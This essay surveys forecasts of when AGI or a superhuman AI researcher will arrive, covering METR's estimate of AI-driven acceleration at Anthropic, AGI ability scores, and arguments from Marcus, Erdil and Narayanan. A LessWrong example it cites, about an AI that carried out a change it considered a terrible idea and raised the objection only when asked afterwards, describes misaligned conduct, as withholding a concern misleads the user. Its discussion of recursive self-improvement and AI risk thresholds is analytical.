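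METR acknowledged that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with companies because it depends on them for access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. But METR was willing to contradict the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

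The true acceleration could be more or less than twofold. METR's reasons for a higher figure, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reports in German, include signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and the likelihood that AI would soon take over more research tasks. The true figure could be lower because the index favors tasks that a program can check, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow.

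### What the AI Futures Project concluded

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's judgments to estimate that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Assigning 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, while adding 80% of the index's 0.9 gain to a baseline of 1 gives 1.72. The estimate retains all the uncertainty in METR's judgments. With the same 80% share, a true acceleration of 1.3 would mean an AI speed-up of about 1.2, and a true acceleration of 3 would mean about 2.4.

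A 1.7-fold speed-up meant progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

The group then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

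| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more to productivity than the last | July or December 2027 |
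| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-only intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | AI keeps taking over research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The research taste, automation and labor uplift methods are conservative in one respect, because they extend recent growth without including any further speed-up from automation. But the latest date and the December 2027 date in the third row both depend on the same staff surveys that METR distrusted. The July 2027 date in that row instead assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so the whole speed-up has come since. Davidson's model assumes the explosion that Erdil doubts, so it can't help settle whether one will happen.

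The earliest date comes from leaving the model unchanged and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important work by itself. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth than the remaining simulations typically had, the predicted date moved later.

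The model gave less than a 4% chance to an AI speed-up of 1.7 or more, so METR's finding is a reason to doubt the model as well as to change the date. The low probability is also some reason to doubt the finding. If the finding is ten times as likely when the speed-up really is that large as when it is smaller, someone who trusted the model and began at 4% would reach only 29%. The AI Futures Project accepted the 1.7 and looked for mistakes in the model instead. It identified several possible mistakes but reached no strong conclusion, and it called the analysis highly preliminary. Until it finds the mistake, the February date deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027.

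### Why 1.7 times the pace takes more than 1.7 times the productivity

METR's estimated speed-up of 1.7 isn't directly comparable to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, because the employees estimated how much more work they do, while METR estimated how much faster the models improve. Much of that improvement comes from chips, and AI does not yet speed up chip production.

By Crox's figures, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year in recent years, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about 46% of that growth and additional computation for the other 54%. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

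Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take much more than 2.5 times as much research work, because ideas become harder to find and experiments still need chips. If doubling the research work done on the same chips makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, a 2.5-fold speedup needs about 6.3 times as much work. By the same arithmetic, staff who were 1.7 times as productive would raise the overall pace only 1.14-fold.

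The 6.3 figure depends heavily on the assumed returns to extra work, but any plausible value for those returns gives a result well above 1.7. Before the study, METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because it would require a remarkable increase in inputs other than training computation. AI labor is one input that could have grown that much. If it did, the 12-fold self-reports may be exaggerated but not absurd.

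### Google DeepMind's steady line and other doubts

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had climbed at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or add to the work. Its Gemini 4 Argon model did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and to investment in how it organizes its work.

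In an interview published on November 29, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report can both be true. AI could be doing a large share of the research while progress holds steady, if ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate, or the change could have come after October. But the October report should count for more because it included a measurement and Kavukcuoglu gave none.

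Google's experience weakens the case for a general speed-up more than the case for one at Anthropic. Google's steady trend fits METR's 1.4 for all developers better than its 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Companies may differ in how well they use AI for research, or the indexes may weight skills differently. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other work by AI agents, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. He watches Anthropic's more closely because he thinks coding matters most for starting a feedback loop. That is a sensible reason to prefer it, but an index weighted toward the skills AI companies train for hardest will also tend to rise fastest.

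The acceleration may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique can speed up progress for a while even if AI isn't speeding up research. But METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so they can't easily explain all of the later change at Anthropic.

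Increased spending is harder to rule out as an explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the increase. METR ruled out training computation, but Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, points out that companies have also enormously expanded the computing power they use to run AI since METR's comparison period. AI uses that computing power to write code and design experiments. So even if AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, it did so with a growing stock of chips, whereas the software-only loop has to work with a fixed stock.

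The same essay distinguishes AI that helps people build better AI from AI that plans and builds its successor by itself. It finds ample evidence of the first and almost none of the second, and raises the question of who specifies the "well-specified tasks" in METR's conclusion. Public data are mostly consistent with this view. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A graph from the company also shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but Naam notes that it shows none that AI completed with full autonomy. At OpenAI, AI needed human help with 14% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

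In June, Marcus made a broader objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He granted that AI had become a useful coding tool but argued that general AI requires new ideas, which faster coding under human control will not supply. The feedback loop can overcome this objection only if AI is good at choosing what to try. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI already predicts better than experts which research ideas will work, but only in some situations. If that skill stays narrow, people will keep choosing research directions, and their judgment will limit the pace.

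### Why Erdil stays at 10–20%

Erdil gave his estimate three weeks after METR published its report, and he still found the evidence too weak. The scenario he doubts, ten years of progress in six months, requires a twentyfold increase in pace. Starting from the pace when AI takes over all research, the loop would achieve this after software improves 560-fold if r is 1.9, or 64-million-fold if r is 1.2. Less improvement would be needed if the pace jumps when AI takes over, as it might with millions of AI researchers starting work.

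METR's doubling could occur even if the loop never gets that far. Even with r at 0.7, a company that suddenly gained a large AI staff would progress faster for a time, but with a fixed stock of chips the gain would then fade. Doubling the pace of progress shows that AI labor is valuable, but it is much weaker evidence on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, has another reason for doubt. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. This comparison is more relevant to how AI will change the economy than to whether AI can improve its own software, because an AI company can rewrite its code without waiting for changes in farming or law.

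Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to once the scenario is broken into parts. For the scenario to happen within about three years, AI must take over all of AI research, its extra labor must make up for the fixed supply of experiments, and r must stay above 1 through many doublings. Neither has published his probabilities in this form. But someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 51% for the whole scenario, while someone who gives each 55% gets 17%.

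## Counting the abilities AI still lacks

The forecasts covered so far extrapolate from something that is already growing, such as computing power, task length or the pace of research. A forecaster can instead list the abilities that make up general intelligence, identify the ones AI lacks and estimate when it will gain the last of them. Hendrycks led the best-known attempt to make such a list. Marcus also signed it, but he and Hendrycks draw different conclusions from the gaps.

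### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. People who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, and the theory groups these related tests into broad abilities. Most major clinical intelligence tests now draw on the theory.

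The paper divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
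| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the grocery list from an earlier day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
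| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

People grade the systems by hand, so two graders can reach different totals. A score of 100% requires high proficiency in every area, which many graduates lack. The list leaves out physical skills, and the paper does not present the score as a predictor of automation.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. A straight line through the two scores reaches 95% around September 2028, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process, and none came from long-term memory storage.

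As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website listed no scores for models newer than GPT-5. Later models have surely gained points, but a system that stores no long-term memories cannot score above 90%.

### Two systems that score 90%

Suppose one system gets full marks for everything except hearing, and another gets full marks for everything except long-term memory storage. Both score 90%. Imagine 100 office jobs, of which 20 require listening and 85 require remembering what happened last week. The system that cannot hear could do 80 of them, but the one that cannot store memories could do only 15. If it worked as a bookkeeper, the system without memory storage would know accounting law perfectly but forget each client and each correction from its manager overnight.

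Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this themselves. They call the condition "amnesia" and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues for averages that penalize uneven abilities. One example is the geometric mean:

score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Each s is the share of the marks earned for one ability, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The proposed measure combines a range of averages, from the simple average to much stricter ones, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. That is a better warning than 57%, but the measure would still give the two systems in the example identical scores. Telling them apart requires measuring how much work depends on each ability, which was deliberately left out of the original paper.

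The missing abilities also matter less if AI can work around them. Companies compensate for weak long-term memory with very long context windows (the text a model can take into account at once) and with software that searches stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience.

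The AI Futures Project's milestones, by contrast, depend only on results. An AI that has to read its own notes every morning but still outperforms a company's programmers counts as an Automated Coder (AC), whatever its memory score. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat AI that can do all AI research without people as a separate milestone, which could come before or after AGI. A low score is therefore weak evidence against Kokotajlo's dates.

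Some critics think the list of abilities is incomplete. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that made a change its user had requested and said it was a terrible idea only when asked afterwards. A good professional would have raised the objection first. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind, the ability to judge what others think. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's much newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Either the test is too easy or it misses part of the skill.

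Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks, rejects human intelligence as the standard for general AI. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, he and his co-authors argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialized and that people cannot see their own blind spots. On that view, a score based on human abilities measures how closely AI resembles people.

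### Khoja's forecast

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, used the score to make a forecast in the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the essay was later reposted, he added that the latest models had made him more confident.

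Hendrycks gave substantial input during the essay's drafting, but the essay presents its opinions as Khoja's and not necessarily those of the other authors, so quoting 2028 as Hendrycks's median would be a mistake.

Khoja and Hiscott sort the gaps by the size of the advance each requires: routine research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as fundamental as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They expect routine work to close the gaps in vision, hearing, reasoning, speed, working memory and memory retrieval, which account for 32 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed. They think long-term memory storage, which accounts for another 10, needs a breakthrough, and that none of the gaps requires a fundamental change.

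The essay's evidence is uneven. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's scores rose from 43.8% with GPT-4o to 70.8% with GPT-5 in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%. That trend supports expecting routine progress. The problem of invented facts also looks fixable, because Anthropic's models invented far fewer than GPT-5, which gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test. But on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. The essay includes no trend for that gap, only an expectation that general progress will help.

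They attribute most of the remaining reasoning errors to poor vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Enlarging a puzzle from another test, without changing its logic, also made models do much worse.

Khoja's forecast depends on AI closing several gaps by the end of 2028. If seven gaps all had to close, and did so independently, each would need about a 91% chance of closing by then to give a 50% chance overall. This calculation overstates the difficulty, since progress in one area often helps another and a score of 95% allows for small weaknesses. But a system with full marks everywhere else would still need more than half of the points for long-term memory storage, so Khoja must think the memory breakthrough is more likely than not to come by the end of 2028.

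### Learning after training

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience. Current models largely lack it because companies stop changing a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. The model can use whatever is in its context window, but the next session starts from the same parameters.

Training a model further on each new experience causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a possible solution: leave the main model unchanged and attach a small set of extra parameters that keep changing. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested training models to learn better within their context, or updating their parameters as they work.

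Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is both larger and easier to solve than most people assume. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes language models as about a quarter of intelligence. He argues that an AI has to keep correcting its picture of the world, however well a company trains it in advance, because the world is so much more complex than any AI or simulator. He also calls forgetting "totally curable" with methods he and his colleagues have developed. Sutton co-founded the company Oak Lab to build AI that learns this way, so he has a stake in both claims.

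Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In April 2026 he had listed similar gaps, naming continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems that researchers still had to solve.

Agreeing that AI lacks continual learning therefore does little to settle when general AI will arrive. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate. If breakthroughs of the required size occurred at random, once every four years on average, the chance of one between Khoja's essay and the end of 2028 would be about 55%. If they occurred once every ten years on average, the chance would be about 27%. Past progress on the other nine abilities gives little reason to prefer either rate.

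### What Marcus thinks is missing

Marcus's objection is older than language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that the popular neural networks of the time lacked three human abilities. People can apply a rule to any item, just as x in algebra can stand for any number. They can combine ideas into structures, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. They can also keep track of a particular individual, such as their own cup, separately from cups in general.

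One of Marcus's examples was a network that learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. A person asked to copy 1111 would answer 1111, but the network answered 1110 because the last digit had always been 0 in training. It could interpolate, or handle new cases similar to its examples, but could not extrapolate the rule to cases outside them. Modern language models are trained on so much text that far fewer questions fall outside their training data. Marcus argues that this makes the failures rarer but does not remove their cause, and that users cannot easily predict them.

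He explains unreliable reasoning the same way. A system that produces statistically plausible output will often be right, but it isn't guaranteed to follow a rule every time. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* in reply to a *Nature* essay that claimed AGI had already arrived. They argue that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. Companies can often game the benchmarks, and flexibility was always central to the idea of AGI.

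Marcus still proposes hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems as the remedy, and he now says the companies have quietly adopted them. In an interview described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he claims that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programs while telling investors a simpler story about scale. The source code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, leaked in March 2026 and ran to more than 500,000 lines. One study estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

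A line count does not show which part of the system decides what to do. The network makes those decisions, and much of the code handles permissions, tools and memory. Still, Marcus is right that the best systems are no longer networks alone. But if general AI requires hybrids and every leading company already builds them, that requirement no longer supports his case for a long wait.

His signature on the definition paper is consistent with all of this. He endorsed a way of measuring the gaps, not Khoja's dates, which are a separate claim. The paper itself only called a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

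### Chollet's unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can work out rules it has never seen, which is close to Marcus's question about extrapolation. Chollet argued on Patel's podcast that language models are a dead end for AGI, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He said OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years because money and attention went to language models instead of other approaches.

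AI models struggled with his puzzles for a while. According to IntuitionLabs, the best score on the second version rose from 54% in December 2025 to 98% in April 2026. Leading models at first scored almost zero on the third version, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 63% on it, or 99% with different software connecting the model to the test, and it outperformed people on 96% of the levels.

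Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces these results and calls them "*extraordinarily* vindicating". While solving the puzzles, Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment, recording where objects were and what each control did. Marcus had campaigned for such symbolic models for nearly a decade.

The result supports Marcus's view that symbols help. But Astra built the description itself, for environments that were new to it, which is evidence against any claim that people must write the rules by hand. It is also evidence against Chollet's claim that language models are a dead end, unless Astra differs from earlier ones in some basic way. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge, as Marcus complains. He thinks the main open question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

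### Proofs of famous problems

The most dramatic evidence of 2026 came from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, and that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of its most powerful computing mode per question.

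On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

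These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's description of language models as systems with gigantic memories that do not invent new solutions, reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. The models could not have retrieved these proofs from memory, because no one had written them down before.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings AGI much closer. Alpöge guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

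His point about guidance is stronger for the Riemann Hypothesis than for the October results, since three hours of computing per problem leaves little room for months of collaboration. The point about checking matters more. Lean is the kind of rule-bound program he wants to combine with neural networks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" model with a checker that accepts no gaps. The combination works well because the checker can reject every bad step, however many the model produces.

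Yudkowsky thinks this kind of success will spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his prediction that the methods will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore agree that AI will succeed first at work that can be checked, but they disagree about how heavily AI research depends on work that programs cannot check, such as choosing a direction.

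The proofs don't raise the AGI score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. An AI could become the best mathematician in history without gaining a point, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of how much AI can do.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. Each group started from a question that at least one of five recent models had gotten wrong at least once in four attempts.

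The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated attempts and the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Given several chances, the same five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

This supports a milder version of Marcus's usual complaint about reliability. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so the small error rate itself explains most of the drop. That error rate still matters in long jobs, because a model that is right 97% of the time at each step would finish 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time, unless something caught its errors. Models should do better on ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that models often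 get wrong.

The models' mistakes fit Khoja's diagnosis better than Marcus's. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the best models had little trouble with most of the other questions, including those on logic. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

Khoja and Hiscott expected routine work to fix AI's problems with vision. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, as Khoja and Hiscott would predict. But letting a model reason for longer helped far less with images than with text, so the technique behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding will probably do less to improve vision.

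## Why some forecasters expect decades

Marcus expects a long wait because he thinks current methods lack something essential. Erdil expects one because he thinks the skills AI has mastered so quickly are a poor guide to the ones most jobs depend on. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect a slow transformation even if AI becomes very capable, because people take decades to reorganize their work around a new technology.

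### Erdil's argument from evolution

Erdil explained his view in 2025 on a podcast with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI. He starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often the hardest to automate. Evolution has refined movement, perception and the pursuit of goals over hundreds of millions of years, but it has had almost no time to refine algebra. People are therefore probably far from the best possible performance at algebra, and a machine can overtake them fairly easily.

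Erdil's evidence is how much people differ in each skill. A chess player rated 2800 almost never loses to one rated 1200, but the two walk and pick up cups about equally well. He takes small differences in a skill as a sign that evolution has heavily optimized it. He thinks evolution has also heavily optimized agency, the ability to carry out a plan and change it when something goes wrong. If he is right, AI could surpass every mathematician and still be far from doing an office manager's job.

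In 2025 he could point to striking failures. In one puzzle by Colin Fraser, an AI has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, and knows that if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must be in the last file, since otherwise every file would be empty, but the models opened files at random. In another puzzle, the password is worth $3 and is equally likely to be in any of ten files, but opening each file costs $1. Finding it takes five or six tries on average, so the best choice is not to play, but the models played and lost money.

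Barnett agreed that these were real weaknesses but expected engineers to fix them within years, perhaps with large-scale reinforcement learning. Games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until someone found the right approach, and he thought only one or two such domains remained. He expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil's median estimate was around 35 years.

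Erdil suspected that more obstacles would appear as AI overcame the known ones, and that each would take a lot of computing power to overcome. By his count, AI had mastered those three domains during a decade in which computing power grew a billionfold, or about a thousandfold per domain. He thought another thousandfold increase by 2030 might be enough for AI to master one more domain, which might not be agency. If AI then needed a further thousandfold increase and computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, that step alone would take 17 years, or a little over seven if algorithms also improved 1.7-fold a year.

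In 2025, Erdil saw no upward trend in general agency that anyone could extrapolate. Evidence since then counts against this view. METR's time horizons now show such a trend for software tasks, and GPT-6 Astra has outperformed people in unfamiliar game-like environments. His own forecast that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027 implies a lot of progress, because some of those games require many hours of planning.

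His argument has held up better for perception and movement. Vision is much older than algebra, and most of the leading models' mistakes on Google's exam of easy questions were in vision. Erdil's laundry-folding prediction for 2027 will need fast progress to come true. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put only five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping.

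These were general-purpose models writing code for a robot, so systems designed for robots may do better. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 on the humanoid test, compared with 46 for GPT-6 Astra. On another simulated test, with a two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Some of the difficulty comes from the control software rather than the model. When researchers gave Astra better software for controlling physical robot arms, it stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts instead of five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

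Erdil's median forecast is now 2040, much earlier than it was in 2023. He had already moved part of the way by 2025, because progress in mathematics had taken about half as long as he expected and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected.

Erdil prefers to judge AI by its economic effects. He once guessed that AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in a decade, and the leading companies have already reached about $100 billion. He said in 2025 that revenue alone would have led him to a shorter timeline, but that AI's weak agency held him back. He also doubts that AI research can speed itself up dramatically on a fixed stock of chips, which would be the fastest way to overcome such weaknesses.

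### From a method to a reorganized workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as earlier technologies did, in stages that each take time. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which both changed the world, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in slides on the same work.

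| Stage | Example | What can delay the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | A model can do well on tests and still be too unreliable to sell |
| Products | An AI code editor | People have to learn what the product is good for |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Companies, laws and training still assume the old way of working |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | – |

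Electric power shows why the last stage takes so long. At first, many factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

Faster research shortens only the first stage. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, turning it into a product takes three, early adoption takes five and adaptation takes twenty, for a total of 30 years. If AI made research ten times as fast, the total would still be more than 28 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, because institutions and regulators limit how quickly people can use new tools.

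Most forecasters with short timelines can accept that institutions will adopt AI slowly. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for years before hospitals changed how they work. In a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly. His argument counts against Kokotajlo's forecast only if the intelligence explosion Kokotajlo expects depends on wide adoption.

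*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. This probably doesn't slow AI research, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for other firms. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, which was 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000. To keep their coding agents for three months, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

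*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, addresses this reply. It reports tentative results suggesting that leading agents still struggle with such research. AI can improve quickly at tasks a program can score, such as making code more efficient, but according to the post, this won't lead to broad recursive self-improvement or explosive progress. OpenAI's figures also show large differences between kinds of research work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

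Their view combines two separate forecasts. The first is that AI will change the economy slowly, which a great deal of historical evidence supports. The second is that AI won't rapidly improve itself, which has much less historical support and depends on how AI research works. Someone could accept the first forecast and still expect a SAR in 2027.

### Freelance projects

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects. The Remote Labor Index, from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to a measure of paid work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

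The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. This fairly described the agents of the time, but a single low score does not show how fast scores will rise. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra.

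Better models are only part of the reason for the increase. According to The Decoder, agents in the mid-2026 results could use more than 30 professional programs and spend up to 24 hours on each project, and a second agent criticized the work so the first could revise it. An employer could set up the same tools, so the improvement is real, but the figures don't show how much of it came from better models. The Decoder also judged that none of the three Fable 5 results published as examples would pass as finished work.

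Even if an AI improves steadily, its automation rate can stay low for years and then jump, because a client rejects a project if one important part is wrong. Suppose each project has ten requirements, and the AI's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 69%, about 2.5% of its projects will pass. If it is a little under 92%, 41% will. This pattern is a problem for forecasters who see low automation rates as a sign that automation is far away.

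The index still leaves out much of what an employee does. A freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, whereas employees often have to find out what their manager wants, remember last month's decisions and notice that the original request was a mistake.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

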